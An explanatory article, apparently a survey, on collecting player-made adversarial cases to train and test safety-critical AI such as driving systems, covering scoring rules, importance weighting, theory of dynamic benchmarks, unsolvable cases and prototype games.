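# Player-generated adversarial environments as training data for safety-critical AI

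## What player-generated adversarial data is and how it is used

Player-generated adversarial data is a collection of situations that people invent to make an AI system, called the target system, fail. A player is anyone who makes these situations for points, prizes, pay or fun, including gamers, contest entrants, crowdworkers and volunteers. Each situation is called a case, and it can be a question, a walk across a street or a whole road junction. Researchers call gathering these cases adversarial collection, and developers use the cases to retrain or test the target system.

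The method is of most interest for safety-critical AI, meaning systems whose errors can injure people or cause serious loss. Examples include driving systems, robot arms that work beside people, and language-model agents with access to a bank account. Researchers developed much of the method on lower-stakes systems that classify sentences or answer questions, so one difficulty is knowing how much of it applies to safety-critical systems.

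### Why ordinary logs are short of danger

The deployment distribution is the set of situations a system meets in real use, each with its real frequency. Logs of daily operation roughly match this distribution, so driving logs contain very few dangerous situations. Ding, Xu and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation* that, in California's records for 2020, at least five companies had cars that drove more than 10,000 miles without a disengagement, in which a human takes over from the software. Those miles were mostly uneventful, so we can learn little from them about what the car will do when a child runs into the lane after a ball.

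The scarcity of such cases is easiest to see with text. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) considers a filter that keeps advertisements off web pages containing hate speech. Suppose one page in 1,000 contains hate speech, and the filter correctly classifies about 95% of both hateful and harmless pages. It then misses a hateful page about once in every 20,000 pages, and an inspector who reads that many will also find about 1,000 harmless pages that the filter wrongly flagged. Reading only the pages on which the filter has low confidence takes less effort, but it finds errors the developers already had reason to suspect. It doesn't find the hateful pages that the filter passes with full confidence, which Attenberg and colleagues call "unknown unknowns".

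Ordinary training compounds the problem. In *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems*, Ettinger, Rao and colleagues (2017) observe that a system trained to keep its average error low gains little from handling rare cases. Their example is negation, which a language system can ignore with little effect on its average score, even though a "not" may reverse the meaning of a sentence.

### One round

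A round is one cycle of collecting cases, retraining the target system and opening it to players again. In *CommonsenseQA 2.0*, Talmor, Yoran and colleagues (2022) built a game of this type around yes/no questions, with the language model RoBERTa-Large as the opponent.

The player sees two phrases, such as "playing card" and "is capable of", and writes a claim using them, such as "a playing card is capable of cutting soft cheese". The model answers immediately, and the player marks its answer right or wrong. The player earns 5 points for beating the model, plus 4 for each phrase used, and 3 points for losing to it. Because the player benefits from marking the model wrong, other people independently answer the same question, and a small statistical model combines their votes, weighting them by each voter's past accuracy. The player loses 3 points if the question fails this check and 2 if the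 voters settle on the opposite answer. Questions that pass are added to the dataset.

Talmor and colleagues retrained the opponent model five times, as the count of unchecked questions reached 1,000, 2,000, 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000. Each retraining fixed weaknesses that players had been exploiting, so they had to find new ones. Over these retrainings, the accuracy of much larger models that no player ever faced fell from 0.74 to 0.66 on newly written questions, which suggests that the later questions were harder in general, not just for the opponent. But when the team changed the rules slightly, by notifying players about their rejected questions, the questions became easier for the models again because players grew wary of anything a voter might dispute. The team eventually kept 14,343 of the 144,682 questions that players had written.

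Attenberg and colleagues had learned the same lesson about rules some years earlier. They first paid players up to 50 cents for any page that the filter misclassified, and players waited minutes or hours to hear whether they had won. The team wanted hateful pages that the filter passed, but when it added instant feedback, players used it to submit harmless pages that the filter flagged, which are easy to find. Some submitted random addresses and claimed each time that the filter was wrong. In the final design, the team asked for one type of error at a time and paid in proportion to the filter's confidence in its mistake.

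How to check a failure depends on the domain. *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Ruef, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) describes a software-security contest that uses a reference program, called the oracle. A reported bug counts only if the oracle passes the test and the target program fails it. In the spring 2015 contest, this check automatically rejected 15,314 of 24,796 submitted tests. For driving, a simulator can detect a collision, or a near miss from the time to collision, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed.

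A case is valid if it has a correct response and that response is recorded correctly. It is solvable if some achievable behaviour avoids failure. The oracle in the security contest establishes both, since a working program has just passed the test. A crash in a simulator does not show that a case is valid or solvable. If a player makes a child appear two metres in front of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the simulator will record a failure that no driver could have prevented.

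### What players make

The smallest player-generated adversarial examples are single inputs. Ettinger and colleagues had contestants slightly alter sentences from real film reviews. A contestant might change "I love this movie!" to "I'm mad for this movie!", which a crude sentiment classifier could misread as negative because of the word "mad". Since only one phrase differs, a classifier's failure on just one of the two sentences points to the cause.

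Players can also supply behaviour inside a scene that somebody else has built. *All Fun and Games* (Holländer, Ou and colleagues, 2020) describes a browser game, modelled on the arcade game Frogger, in which players walk a character across lanes of traffic. The software records which gaps between cars they accept, where they wait and when they are hit. The aim was to gather risky pedestrian behaviour from which a car's software could later learn to predict real pedestrians. Players are not trying to defeat an AI system, but an adversarial version would only need a driving system to control the approaching cars.

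At the largest scale, a player makes a whole environment, or a defended system that others try to defeat. Ding and colleagues write a driving scenario as x = {S, I, B}, where S is the static surroundings, I is the starting state of everything that moves, and B is the behaviour that follows. The walkers in the street-crossing game control one part of B. A player who also draws the junction, parks the van that hides the child and times the arriving car controls all of x. In a contest run by Ruef and colleagues, each team wrote a pair of programs representing a bank and a cash machine, and rival teams with access to the connection between them tried to steal or alter the balances. Similarly, players of the online game Tensor Trust write instructions to guard a language model and then attack one another's defences.

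Larger test cases can expose more faults in a model, but they are harder to check. Someone who didn't write a sentence can judge it in seconds, whereas a reviewer of a simulated road junction has to check for errors in its geometry, physics and timing.

### Origins

Getting useful work out of play goes back to games with a purpose, in which people perform a task that computers do badly as a side effect of enjoying themselves. The standard example is the ESP Game, which the computer scientist Luis von Ahn and his colleague Laura Dabbish put online in 2003. *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* explains that two strangers who cannot communicate see the same picture and score when both type the same word. Because they answer independently, their agreement is decent evidence that the word describes the picture. Words that earlier pairs had agreed on became taboo for that picture, which forced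 later pairs towards less obvious labels. In four months, 13,630 people produced 1,271,451 labels.

Players of the ESP Game had no opponent to defeat. *Beat the Machine* gave players one in 2011, and the build-it-break-it contests, which began with security contests in 2015, gave builders and attackers separate roles and separate prizes. Ettinger and colleagues applied the format to language systems. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) had crowdworkers attack a detector of offensive messages, retrained it on the successful attacks, and then had the workers attack it again.

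*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), from a group at Facebook AI Research and several universities, turned this loop into a public platform. It opened with four language tasks, each run over several rounds in which people tried to fool a current model and others checked the failures. *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022) later reduced the work of setting up a new task to writing a short configuration file. Google's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* (2021) describes a related effort, CATS4ML, in which entrants searched existing benchmarks for troublesome examples.

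### Training, stress testing and estimating a failure rate

Developers who train on player-made cases need the recorded answers to be right, because a system learns wrong answers just as readily. They also need to include ordinary data. Kiela and colleagues cite a question-answering experiment in which training only on adversarial questions hurt performance on normal ones, while training on both preserved or slightly improved it. Attenberg and colleagues warn that giving extra weight to a model's largest mistakes can be "catastrophic for learning", much as a few outliers can pull a fitted line away from the other points. Unsolvable cases are also risky, because a driving system penalized for crashes it could not have avoided may learn to drive very slowly.

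Stress testing is less demanding. The tester wants to know whether the system can fail in a given way, and one valid, solvable, realistic case is enough to show that it can, no matter how often the situation occurs. But if players find no failures, the system may still have some. Ruef and colleagues concede that attackers may not find every defect, because they may lack time or skill, or may concentrate on the easy targets.

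Adversarially collected data is not enough to estimate how often a system will fail in deployment. If p(x) is the frequency of situation x in the deployment distribution, and f(x) is 1 when the system fails in x and 0 otherwise, then the failure rate that a regulator or an insurer cares about is the sum of p(x)f(x) over all situations. Players produce situations with some other frequency q(x), the player distribution, so counting their successes gives the sum of q(x)f(x), which can differ greatly from the deployment rate. On the hate-speech filter, Attenberg and colleagues found errors in 27% of the pages that players submitted, against 9% in a sample spread evenly across the filter's confidence scores, and neither figure is the filter's error rate on the web. The offensive-message detector that Dinan and colleagues started from scores exactly zero on the attacks they collected, because they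 counted only messages that got past it.

q is not fixed either. When workers wrote offensive messages for Dinan and colleagues, 18.2% of the messages contained profanity if there was no model to beat, compared with 2.6% in the first round with a model to beat and 1.2% by the third. In the game run by Talmor and colleagues, players beat the model with 26.8% of their questions in the ten days before the team began showing them a chart of their own performance, and with 35% in the ten days after. This comparison had no control group, but it is a reason to hesitate before treating players' success rate as a property of the system alone. Dynabench publishes such a rate, the validated model error rate, which is the number of confirmed failures divided by the number of examples collected. It ranged from 33% to 44% across the four initial tasks, and Kiela and colleagues warn against comparing even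 those rates with one another.

### The case for players and the case against

Those who favour using players argue first that players are ingenious. Players in *Beat the Machine* looked for failures that sampling would rarely find, and the filter had been 100% confident in its answer for a quarter of the errors they found. Programs can also search for failures. Ding and colleagues describe an automated attacker that adjusts a scenario generator to maximise the expected risk to the driving system. But in language, Dinan and colleagues note, a small edit can change what a sentence means, and people notice this when a weak model does not. Kiela and colleagues also argue that the worst case matters more than the average one in critical systems that deal with people. Ettinger and colleagues expect the public to attack any released language system for fun. If they are right, the inputs these systems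 receive in deployment already include attacks by players, which is much less plausible for driving systems on a motorway.

Scale and cost are also advantages of using players, though the cost figures conflict. Talmor and colleagues paid $0.17 per question, about half the cost of an earlier dataset built without a game. Kiela and colleagues put one adversarial dataset at about $1.00 per example, compared with $0.50 and $0.64 for two conventional ones. They expect the price to rise as models improve and more attempts fail, but they also expect each example to be more useful. For driving, the greatest advantage is that Holländer and colleagues can record as many collisions as they like without anyone getting hurt.

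Critics, and often advocates, worry about selection. Kiela and colleagues accept that unnatural data is "a real risk", since crowdworkers do not represent the general population and the setting is artificial. They also fear that players will concentrate on the quirks of one target model, so that each retrained version loses what its predecessor had learned. They propose collecting data against several different models and continuing to test on every earlier round. A few players can also write most of a dataset. Of the 2,537 people who played Talmor and colleagues' game, 55 wrote more than 85% of the final dataset. Checking reduces errors but does not eliminate them. About 8% of the questions that passed that game's automatic check still had the wrong answer when the team compared them with expert labels. Holländer and colleagues admit that people may behave differently in a game because losing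 points is a milder outcome than being run over.

### What the evidence can show

Different kinds of evidence address different parts of this dispute. A mathematical result holds whenever its assumptions do, so the remaining question is whether real players satisfy them. A prototype game can show that people will play it and that their play produces usable cases. Testing whether a system trained on those cases performs better requires a controlled experiment, in which two systems differ only in how people gathered their data. Dinan and colleagues, for example, collected 3,000 offensive messages from workers who were trying to beat a model and 3,000 from workers who had no model to beat. Contest records show how people behave when points or money are at stake, including how they cheat. Audits of finished datasets reveal wrong answers and uneven coverage of topics.

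Coverage is the share of relevant kinds of situation that a collection contains. Measuring it requires a list of those kinds, and the result will be no better than the list. Realism is how closely a case and the behaviour in it match what could happen in real use, so measuring it requires real behaviour for comparison. Holländer and colleagues compared their players with published observations of pedestrians in Greece, Australia and China, although the players were in Germany, Austria, France, Italy and the Netherlands.

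## What theory says about training and testing on chosen hard cases

A developer who retrains a driving system on player cases has to decide how much those cases should count next to ordinary data. Let the loss be a number that measures how badly the system responds in a situation. In the simplest version it is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If p is the deployment distribution and q is the player distribution, training searches for the system with the smallest value of

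(1 − λ) × (average loss over p) + λ × (average loss over q)

where λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on player cases. Minimising this sum amounts to training on one mixed collection in which players made a share λ of the cases.

### What the weight trades away

Suppose ambushes, such as a child running out from behind a parked van, make up 0.1% of the scenes a car meets but 80% of the scenes players build. The rest of both are ordinary scenes. The system fails on 30% of ambushes and 0.01% of ordinary scenes. With λ at 0, training gives little weight to fixing the ambush failures, because ambushes are only one scene in a thousand. Setting λ to 1 gives little weight to preserving good behaviour in ordinary traffic, which appears in only a fifth of the player-built scenes.

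Suppose the developer finds a change that cuts ambush failures from 30% to 10% but raises ordinary failures from 0.01% to 0.05%, perhaps because the car brakes hard for harmless shadows and other cars run into it. On the road, the total failure rate rises from 0.04% to 0.06%. On player cases, it falls from 24% to 8%. Under the formula, the change counts as an improvement once λ exceeds about 0.12%, or one player case in every 800.

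This doesn't mean that λ should be close to zero. If an ambush failure may kill someone while an ordinary failure dents a bumper, the loss should be larger for the ambush. The trade-off also disappears if a single system can handle both kinds of scene, because that system minimises the sum for every λ. But often no system can handle both. For example, a car that cannot see behind parked vans has to choose one speed for passing them, whether or not a child is behind one.

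### Turning player failures into a failure rate

The deployment failure rate is the sum of p(x)f(x), where f(x) marks a failure. To estimate it from player cases, we multiply and divide by q(x):

sum of p(x)f(x) = sum of q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × f(x)

The right-hand side is an average over player cases in which each failure has weight p(x)/q(x), called the importance weight. Statisticians call this method importance sampling. With n player cases, the tester adds up the weights of the failures and divides by n.

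For the ambush example, the calculation looks like this:

| Kind of scene | Share of real exposure | Share of player cases | Failure rate | Weight | Part of raw rate | Part of weighted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambush | 0.1% | 80% | 30% | 0.00125 | 24% | 0.03% |
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 20% | 0.01% | 4.995 | 0.002% | 0.01% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | | 24% | 0.04% |

The raw rate is 600 times too high, and the weights correct it exactly, but only on average. A set of 1,000 player cases should contain about 240 ambush failures and 0.02 ordinary ones, so the tester will usually see no ordinary failures and report a failure rate of 0.03%. If one ordinary failure appears, its large weight adds 0.5 percentage points, making the estimate more than ten times the true rate. Player cases are therefore an inefficient way to measure failures in ordinary traffic, even with perfect weights.

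Scenes that no player builds are a worse problem. Suppose low sun on a wet road makes up 0.05% of real exposure, and the system fails in half of such scenes. Ordinary scenes now make up 99.85%. The true failure rate is 0.03% from ambushes, 0.01% from ordinary scenes and 0.025% from low sun, or about 0.065% in total. The weighted estimate is still 0.04%. No weighting can recover the difference, because there are no low-sun cases to weight, and the denominator of p(x)/q(x) is zero for those scenes. Collecting a million more cases from the same players wouldn't help, and the tester couldn't detect the gap from the data.

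### A driving test with known probabilities

The correction works well when a program chooses the hard cases and records how likely it was to choose each one. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, built such a test for simulated highway driving. They used University of Michigan recordings of people driving instrumented cars to count how often a driver at a given speed and spacing changed lanes, braked or accelerated. These counts gave them the probability of each of 33 manoeuvres at each moment in ordinary driving.

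In the simulation, the surrounding cars mostly choose manoeuvres with these natural probabilities. Every second, the program takes each manoeuvre a nearby car could make and multiplies its natural probability by the estimated chance that it leads to a crash with the tested car. If any car is dangerous, the program picks the most dangerous one and makes its dangerous manoeuvres more likely. Each time a car chooses a manoeuvre using altered probabilities, the program records the manoeuvre's natural probability divided by its altered one. The product of these ratios is the weight of the whole test. If a car cuts in after the program has raised the probability of this from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2, the weight is 0.0002. A second such cut-in would reduce it to 0.00000004.

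One of the two driving systems they tested crashed in 4.6% of these tests, each of which covered 400 metres. Its actual rate was one crash per 1.54 million miles, or about one in 6 million tests, so the raw figure was too high by a factor of nearly 300,000. After weighting, the rates for all five types of collision matched those from simulated natural traffic, within the precision the team had set. Reaching that precision took 23,200 tests with altered traffic and 141 million with natural traffic, about 6,000 times as many. For the other system, natural traffic required about 500 times as many tests.

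Feng and colleagues also had to keep q above zero wherever a failure can occur, the condition that low sun breaks in the example above. They did this by having the dangerous car sometimes choose from its natural probabilities, so that every natural manoeuvre stayed possible. The guarantee still covers only what their natural traffic contains. They used recordings from dry highways in daylight and did not test the car's perception, so the estimate does not cover failures in rain or darkness.

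*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) extends the approach by fitting the altered probabilities to the specific car being tested. Ideally, each manoeuvre is given a probability proportional to its frequency in natural driving multiplied by the chance that it leads to a crash. Players searching for failures look for manoeuvres that are likely to cause a crash, but have no reason to consider how often those manoeuvres occur in natural driving.

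Nobody knows q for player-made cases, because there is no record of how likely a player was to draw a particular junction, park a van at the corner and send a child out as the car arrived. A tester could sort player cases into kinds and count them, as in the table, but this assumes that players' ambushes are as hard as real ones. If the system fails on 30% of players' ambushes but only 5% of real ones, the true failure rate is 0.015%, while the weighted estimate is still 0.04%. The tester also needs to know how common ambushes are on real roads. If they make up 0.2% of exposure instead of 0.1%, the estimate rises from 0.04% to 0.07%.

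Weighted estimates are less reliable when players design whole environments. Feng and colleagues cite a proof that the uncertainty of such an estimate can grow exponentially with the number of variables whose probabilities the tester alters. They avoided this by altering fewer than 2% of nearby cars' manoeuvres, but a player who designs a whole scene alters almost everything in it. It would be more practical to let players discover kinds of failure, then use road data to estimate how often each kind occurs and how hard its real examples are.

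### Why progress can stall after a few rounds

Players respond to each retrained system, so both q and the training data change from round to round. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) models this process mathematically for classifiers, which assign each situation to a category.

In their model, developers start with ordinary data and train a classifier that gets at most a fraction ε of it wrong. People then find all the situations that the classifier gets wrong, in proportion to how often they occur. The next training set mixes the ordinary data with the errors from every round so far, in equal parts, and the cycle repeats. At the end, all the classifiers decide each situation by majority vote. The model assumes that every label is right, that data is unlimited and that a perfect classifier exists. Shirali and colleagues chose these generous assumptions partly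 to make any negative results more convincing.

The first three rounds help a lot. Suppose ε is 1% and the ordinary data matches the deployment distribution. The first classifier is wrong in at most 1% of situations. Those errors make up half of the second classifier's training data, so it can repeat at most 2% of them without exceeding its own 1% limit. Both classifiers are therefore wrong in at most 2% of 1%, or 0.02%, of situations. By the same reasoning, the third classifier and the first are both wrong in at most 0.03% of situations, and the third and the second in at most 0.06%. A majority vote of the three is wrong only if at least two are wrong, so its error rate is at most the sum of these figures, which is 0.11%, or 11ε².

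Shirali and colleagues prove that this kind of progress may stop after three rounds. In the sequence they construct, each classifier makes a large set of new errors plus a small set that all the classifiers share. The shared errors make up so little of each new batch that the next classifier can repeat them and still stay within its error limit. In driving, for example, players might find a big weakness with reversing lorries in one round and with cyclists in the next, along with a few failures with mirrored shopfronts each time. Each retraining fixes the big weakness, but the shopfront failures remain. In the constructed sequence, the classifiers' vote is always wrong in at least ε²/8 of situations, whatever weights the developers use to mix the data or count the votes. Tuning λ from round to round therefore can't rule this outcome out.

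Later rounds could still help considerably, because with ε at 1%, ε²/8 is 0.00125%, 88 times smaller than the 0.11% guaranteed after three rounds. The proof also shows only that a bad sequence exists, not how common such sequences are.

Shirali and colleagues ran simulations to see whether such cases arise in practice, using CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. They kept only the images that a base model classified correctly, so they knew a perfect score was possible, and increased the weight of the images each new model got wrong. Over 100 runs, the average error of the vote levelled off above zero. Fifty runs on pairs of sentences gave a similar but noisier result. Runs in which the early errors overlapped as in the proof tended to end with higher error, with correlations of 0.46 for images and 0.68 for sentences. The models were small and no people took part, so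 experiments with human players over many rounds are a separate test.

Equal mixing also dilutes the ordinary data. By the eleventh classifier, it makes up one-eleventh of the training set, so an overall error limit of 1% allows errors on up to 11% of ordinary situations. This is one way a system can get worse at situations it used to handle, and it is the same trade-off that λ describes.

Wrong labels make the problem worse. Suppose that 2% of situations are labeled by coin flip, and that the classifier gets half of these wrong, along with 0.5% of the rest. About two-thirds of the apparent errors that people collect for the next round are then coin-flip cases. Shirali and colleagues prove that, when random labels are more common than ε, such cases can fill a substantial share of the training data. Training then puts less weight on situations that have a right answer.

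They also found a design that lowers the guaranteed error to the order of ε³. It runs the three-round process three times, adds the errors of each finished vote to the data for the next run, and then combines the three results in a final vote. However, it needs nine rounds and careful coordination.

Real players differ from the people in this model because they return only the errors they happen to find and enjoy finding. Shirali and colleagues point out that this strengthens the negative results, since progress may stall even with ideal searchers. It also weakens the positive results, because the guarantee after three rounds requires the second classifier to see all of the first one's errors in the right proportions. That guarantee also applies to the majority vote rather than to the latest system. Voting is awkward for a car, because there is no majority if one system would swerve left,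 another would swerve right and the third would brake.

### Cases that no system could pass

A case with no safe response has much the same effect as a case with a random label. The system fails it in every round, however much it trains, so a game that rewards players for failures keeps rewarding them for that case. If the reward grows as the system's score falls, players gain the most by making impossible cases.

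In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) saw this happen with an automated attacker. They trained one program to build mazes in which a second program, the agent, would score as little as possible, and the builder learned to put the goal where the agent couldn't reach it. In driving, *Adversarial Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles in Lane-Change Scenarios* (2020) warns that surrounding cars may learn to rush straight at the tested car. Ding and colleagues note more generally that a badly chosen measure of risk produces scenes that are either trivial or too unlikely to occur on real roads.

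Dennis and colleagues' remedy is to reward the builder for regret, which is the best achievable score in a case minus the agent's score. If reaching the goal scores 1 and failing scores 0, a sealed maze has a regret of 0 − 0 = 0 and an easy maze has a regret of 1 − 1 = 0. A maze that the agent fails but could have solved has a regret of 1 − 0 = 1. The builder therefore gets no reward for impossible cases. If the agent also gets a bonus for finishing quickly, the builder gets the most reward for the easiest maze that the agent still fails, so difficulty rises gradually as the agent improves.

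Nobody knows the best achievable score in advance, so Dennis and colleagues trained a second agent and used its score instead. They estimated regret by subtracting the first agent's average score from the second agent's best score over several attempts. They then tested the trained agents on mazes that people had designed. In one, Labyrinth, agents trained with regret succeeded in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for those trained against the score-minimising builder and 0% for those trained on random layouts. In a harder maze, regret-trained agents succeeded in 18% of trials and those trained against the score-minimising builder in none. The success rates are modest and the grid mazes are simple, but the ranking of the methods fits the theory.

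Super Mario Maker, Nintendo's game in which players design levels for one another, excludes unsolvable levels more simply, by requiring creators to finish their own level before they can publish it. This needs no second agent, and it keeps some levels that would be lost by selecting on estimated regret. If a maze is solvable but too hard for both agents, each scores 0, so its estimated regret is 0 even though its true regret is 1. A skilled creator can still show that the maze is solvable by finishing it.

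But a creator who has hidden a child behind a van knows exactly when to brake. Finishing the scene therefore shows that a collision was physically avoidable, but not that a careful driver without that knowledge would have avoided it. The creator may also succeed only once in a hundred attempts. The second agent in the maze experiments has no such advance knowledge, although counting only its best attempt also rewards some luck. For a safety game, it would be better to also require a player who has not seen the scene to finish it. Even then, the finishing rule would only filter out impossible cases, and the game would still need to reward cases that the target system fails separately.

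*From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar filter on simulated driving. An automated attacker takes a recorded traffic scene and redirects one nearby car to cause a collision. A scene counts as solvable if a rule-based expert driver completes at least 85% of the route without crashing. The expert knows exactly where every other car will go, so it has the same advantage as a creator finishing their own level. The team used the expert's results to retrain the attacker to prefer solvable scenes.

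This reduced the number of unsolvable scenes from 606 to 20 and raised the solvable share from 96.05% to 99.87%. The scenes stayed about as dangerous, with the average minimum time to collision at 0.58 seconds before and after. Mei and colleagues then trained driving systems in several ways and tested them on 98 scenes that they had kept out of training, both as recorded and with an attacking car:

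| Training method | Crash rate, normal scenes | Crash rate, adversarial scenes | Training steps to get below 16% crashes in normal scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 18.65% | 40.31% | Never reached |
| Unrestricted attacker | 15.95% | 35.77% | 950,002 |
| Solvable scenes | 14.79% | 33.27% | 692,842 |
| Solvable scenes, chosen by predicted failure | 11.80% | 31.37% | 564,274 |

The last method also predicts how likely the current system is to succeed in each scene, and trains it more often on scenes it will probably fail. This method reached the target in 40.6% fewer steps than the unrestricted attacker.

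Mei and colleagues also expect unsolvable scenes to make a system overly cautious, but their results only partially support filtering them out. The filter lowered the crash rate in normal traffic by 1.16 percentage points, which is within the variation between training runs, and most of the remaining improvement came from choosing scenes by predicted failure. The filter's effect may have been small because only about 4% of the original scenes were unsolvable. Filtering could matter much more in a game where players earn points for crashes and nothing stops them from building impossible scenes. Choosing scenes by predicted failure would also be risky without a filter, because an impossible scene always looks like the one the system most needs to practise. These results come from a preprint with no human players. Even the best system crashed in 11.80% of normal nine-second scenes, so the findings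 may not apply to training a better driver.

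## Prototype games and platforms that collect hard cases

Mei and colleagues used a program as the attacker. To get hard scenes from people instead, a developer needs a game that strangers will play and a way to tell real failures from false claims. Several groups have built prototypes, which differ most in how they check players' submissions.

### Hiding from a pedestrian detector

In July 2023, passers-by in Bristol could play a game in which they tried to cross a play area without a camera system recognising them as pedestrians. The artist Tomo Kihara and the designer Daniel Coppen built the game, which ran for five days at the M Shed museum, according to designboom's *this street-based game challenges you to get hit by a self-driving car*. The system uses a Single Shot Detector, a widely used type of program that finds and labels objects in an image.

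*How (not) to get hit by a self-driving car*, by Kihara and Coppen, describes a game in which players see themselves on a large screen, each with a percentage showing how confident the detector is that they are a pedestrian. Players lose if their percentage passes a set limit and win if they reach the far side before it does. Some turned cartwheels or wore disguises. Hackaday reports that when the game came to the Asian Art Museum in San Francisco in March 2024, a journalist crossed behind a stop sign and the detector labelled him "fire". In Kotaku's *Toss Yourself In Front Of A Moving Car*, the writer tried hopping across with traffic cones on head and arms, and lost within seconds.

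Checking a failure takes almost no effort in this game, because every player is a person and the detector is wrong whenever it doesn't recognise one as a pedestrian. Nobody has to vote on the answer, and players can't gain anything by lying about it. Some cases may not be solvable, though. For a showing in Tokyo, Kihara and Playfool (Coppen's studio) asked whether AI could detect a child hiding in a cardboard box. A detector can't recognise a child who is hidden from the camera, although a cautious car could still avoid the box.

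Winners choose whether the makers may keep their anonymised footage or must delete it immediately. Kotaku noticed that several winners ran out of time before choosing, so their footage was deleted by default. Deletion by default is good for privacy, but it limits the collection to footage from winners who agreed to share it before time ran out.

The scoring also steers players away from the failures the makers most want to find. Kihara and Coppen hope to expose failures to detect small children and wheelchair users, and to correct for training data that comes mostly from a few places, particularly California. But the game rewards players for disguising themselves. A developer would learn more from the detector missing a wheelchair user on an ordinary crossing than from it missing an adult under a blanket, yet both count as one win. The makers plan to take the game to more cities, which would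 bring in different people and clothes but wouldn't change that incentive.

A win is also weak evidence that a real car would hit the player. According to Hackaday, the makers point out that cars with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and other advanced sensors are much harder to fool. The makers also do not know for certain that any developer uses this detector. They rely on experts who suggest that developers use it or similar ones, according to Freethink's *You win this street game by getting "hit" by a self-driving car*.

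In 2023, the makers were looking for research institutions to take the footage. The Tokyo text says only that the data "could contribute" to technical development. Neither the makers nor the outlets that covered the game report that anyone has trained a system on the footage, or how many clips exist. The installation therefore shows that people will queue up to find a detector's blind spots, but not that developers can use what they find.

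Deviation Game, a later party game by the same makers, has a stricter rule. Players make drawings that people recognise but AI struggles with, as Kihara and Playfool describe in *From Lab to Living Room*. A pedestrian game with this rule would also check whether onlookers could tell that the thing under the cones was a person. That would exclude disguises so complete that no camera could be expected to see through them.

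### Driving games

The street game produces footage of pedestrians but no record of how a car should respond. Driving games can record both the situation and the driver's response. In *A gamified simulator and physical platform for self-driving algorithm training and validation* (Siegel, Pappas and colleagues, 2019), players steer a buggy around a track. The simulator saves an image 30 times a second from a virtual camera on the front of the buggy, along with the steering angle and throttle position. A neural network can then learn to predict the steering angle from the image.

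In the first version, players scored by collecting coins placed along the lane. The coins were supposed to keep players on the road, but players could leave the track and come back without penalty, which would have taught the network to do the same. The team replaced the coins with invisible walls along the lane markings. Like the rule changes in earlier games, this fixed the data by changing what players could do. It also meant that players could no longer show how to recover after leaving the lane.

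Siegel and colleagues collected 224,293 images, about half from human driving and half from a simple program that steered using exact measurements of the distance to the walls. They mirrored each image to balance left and right turns, which brought the total to almost 450,000. Before training, they discarded samples from the human drivers in which the buggy was stationary, braking, reversing or pressed against a wall, so that the network would not learn from "near crash" situations.

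Filtering out the moments when something was going wrong was reasonable for lane following, but it means we can learn little from the result about hard cases. The paper presents games as a way to collect rare, dangerous events, and the drivers weren't trying to make an AI system fail either. The experiment does test whether driving data from a game can be used to control a physical vehicle.

The team built a one-tenth-scale radio-controlled car and a track made of foam gym tiles. They had trained more than 25 versions of the network on simulated images and chosen the two that predicted steering best. In the simulator, the network completed more than 20 laps without incident from some starting positions, but from others it bounced between the invisible walls until a person freed it. It also struggled with sharp right-angled corners.

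The team then moved the networks to the model car without retraining them on real images. They did adjust the image processing, for example by changing the brightness range that counts as white and masking out the car's suspension. The car followed straight lines and sweeping corners and repeatedly completed several laps before something went wrong. It drove at about 10 km/h with jerky steering, and a person controlled the throttle. Half of the training images came from the program, so the successful laps don't show how much the human driving added.

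*CommonRoad-Game* (Bi and Wang, 2026) describes a simulator that comes closer to adversarial collection. A person drives one car with a keyboard or a steering wheel and pedals, while a motion planner, the part of a driving system that chooses the car's path and speed, drives another. The software records each car's position, speed and direction, then exports the encounter as a scenario in CommonRoad, a standard format for testing motion planners. Other researchers can run their own planners on the exported file without installing the game.

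The simulator represents each car as a rectangle. It reports a failure if the human's car overlaps another vehicle or an obstacle, or crosses the edge of the road. This check is easy to compute but does not determine who was at fault. If the person rams a stationary autonomous car, the simulator reports the same collision as it would if the planner had failed to brake. A game that awarded points per collision would need another rule to keep ramming from being the easiest way to score.

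Bi and Wang had a person drive aggressively against two planners, changing lanes suddenly, stopping in front of the autonomous car and blocking its path. The first planner adjusts its speed to keep a safe gap behind the vehicle ahead. When the person cut in and stopped, it slowed and stopped too. The second predicts where the human's car will be over a short period, assuming constant speed and direction. In a similar encounter it changed lanes, which made the two cars interact more closely. The paper reports no collision in either run. A third run placed two autonomous cars and one human driver on the same road, to show that the software could handle them together.

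The first planner's stop shows that the cut-in was solvable without advance knowledge, whereas a creator who must finish their own level knows what is coming. A collector could run every player-made scene against several planners and keep the scenes that at least one planner survives and at least one fails.

Bi and Wang also measured timing, which matters more in a game than in an ordinary simulation because a person must react to the screen. The simulator moves the cars every hundredth of a second, while the planner works in steps of a tenth of a second and sometimes takes much longer to compute. Without correction, simulated time drifted from real time by up to 2 seconds. A car at 50 km/h covers about 28 metres in that time, so the player's braking would no longer match the situation they saw. Running the planner separately and pacing the simulation against a clock reduced the largest drift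 to 0.09 seconds, though the simulation still slowed to a tenth of normal speed at its slowest.

Once exported, these encounters may not be fair tests of a new planner. The human driver reacted to the original planner, but the recorded car follows the same path whatever the new one does. Suppose the person cut in five metres ahead of the autonomous car. A slower planner may be 30 metres behind at that moment, so the scene becomes harmless. A faster one may be alongside, so the recorded car drives into its door, and the planner may have no way to avoid the collision. Bi and Wang suggest using the recordings to train driving models as well as to test planners, but they report no such training and do not say how many people drove.

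### Catching careless or dishonest players

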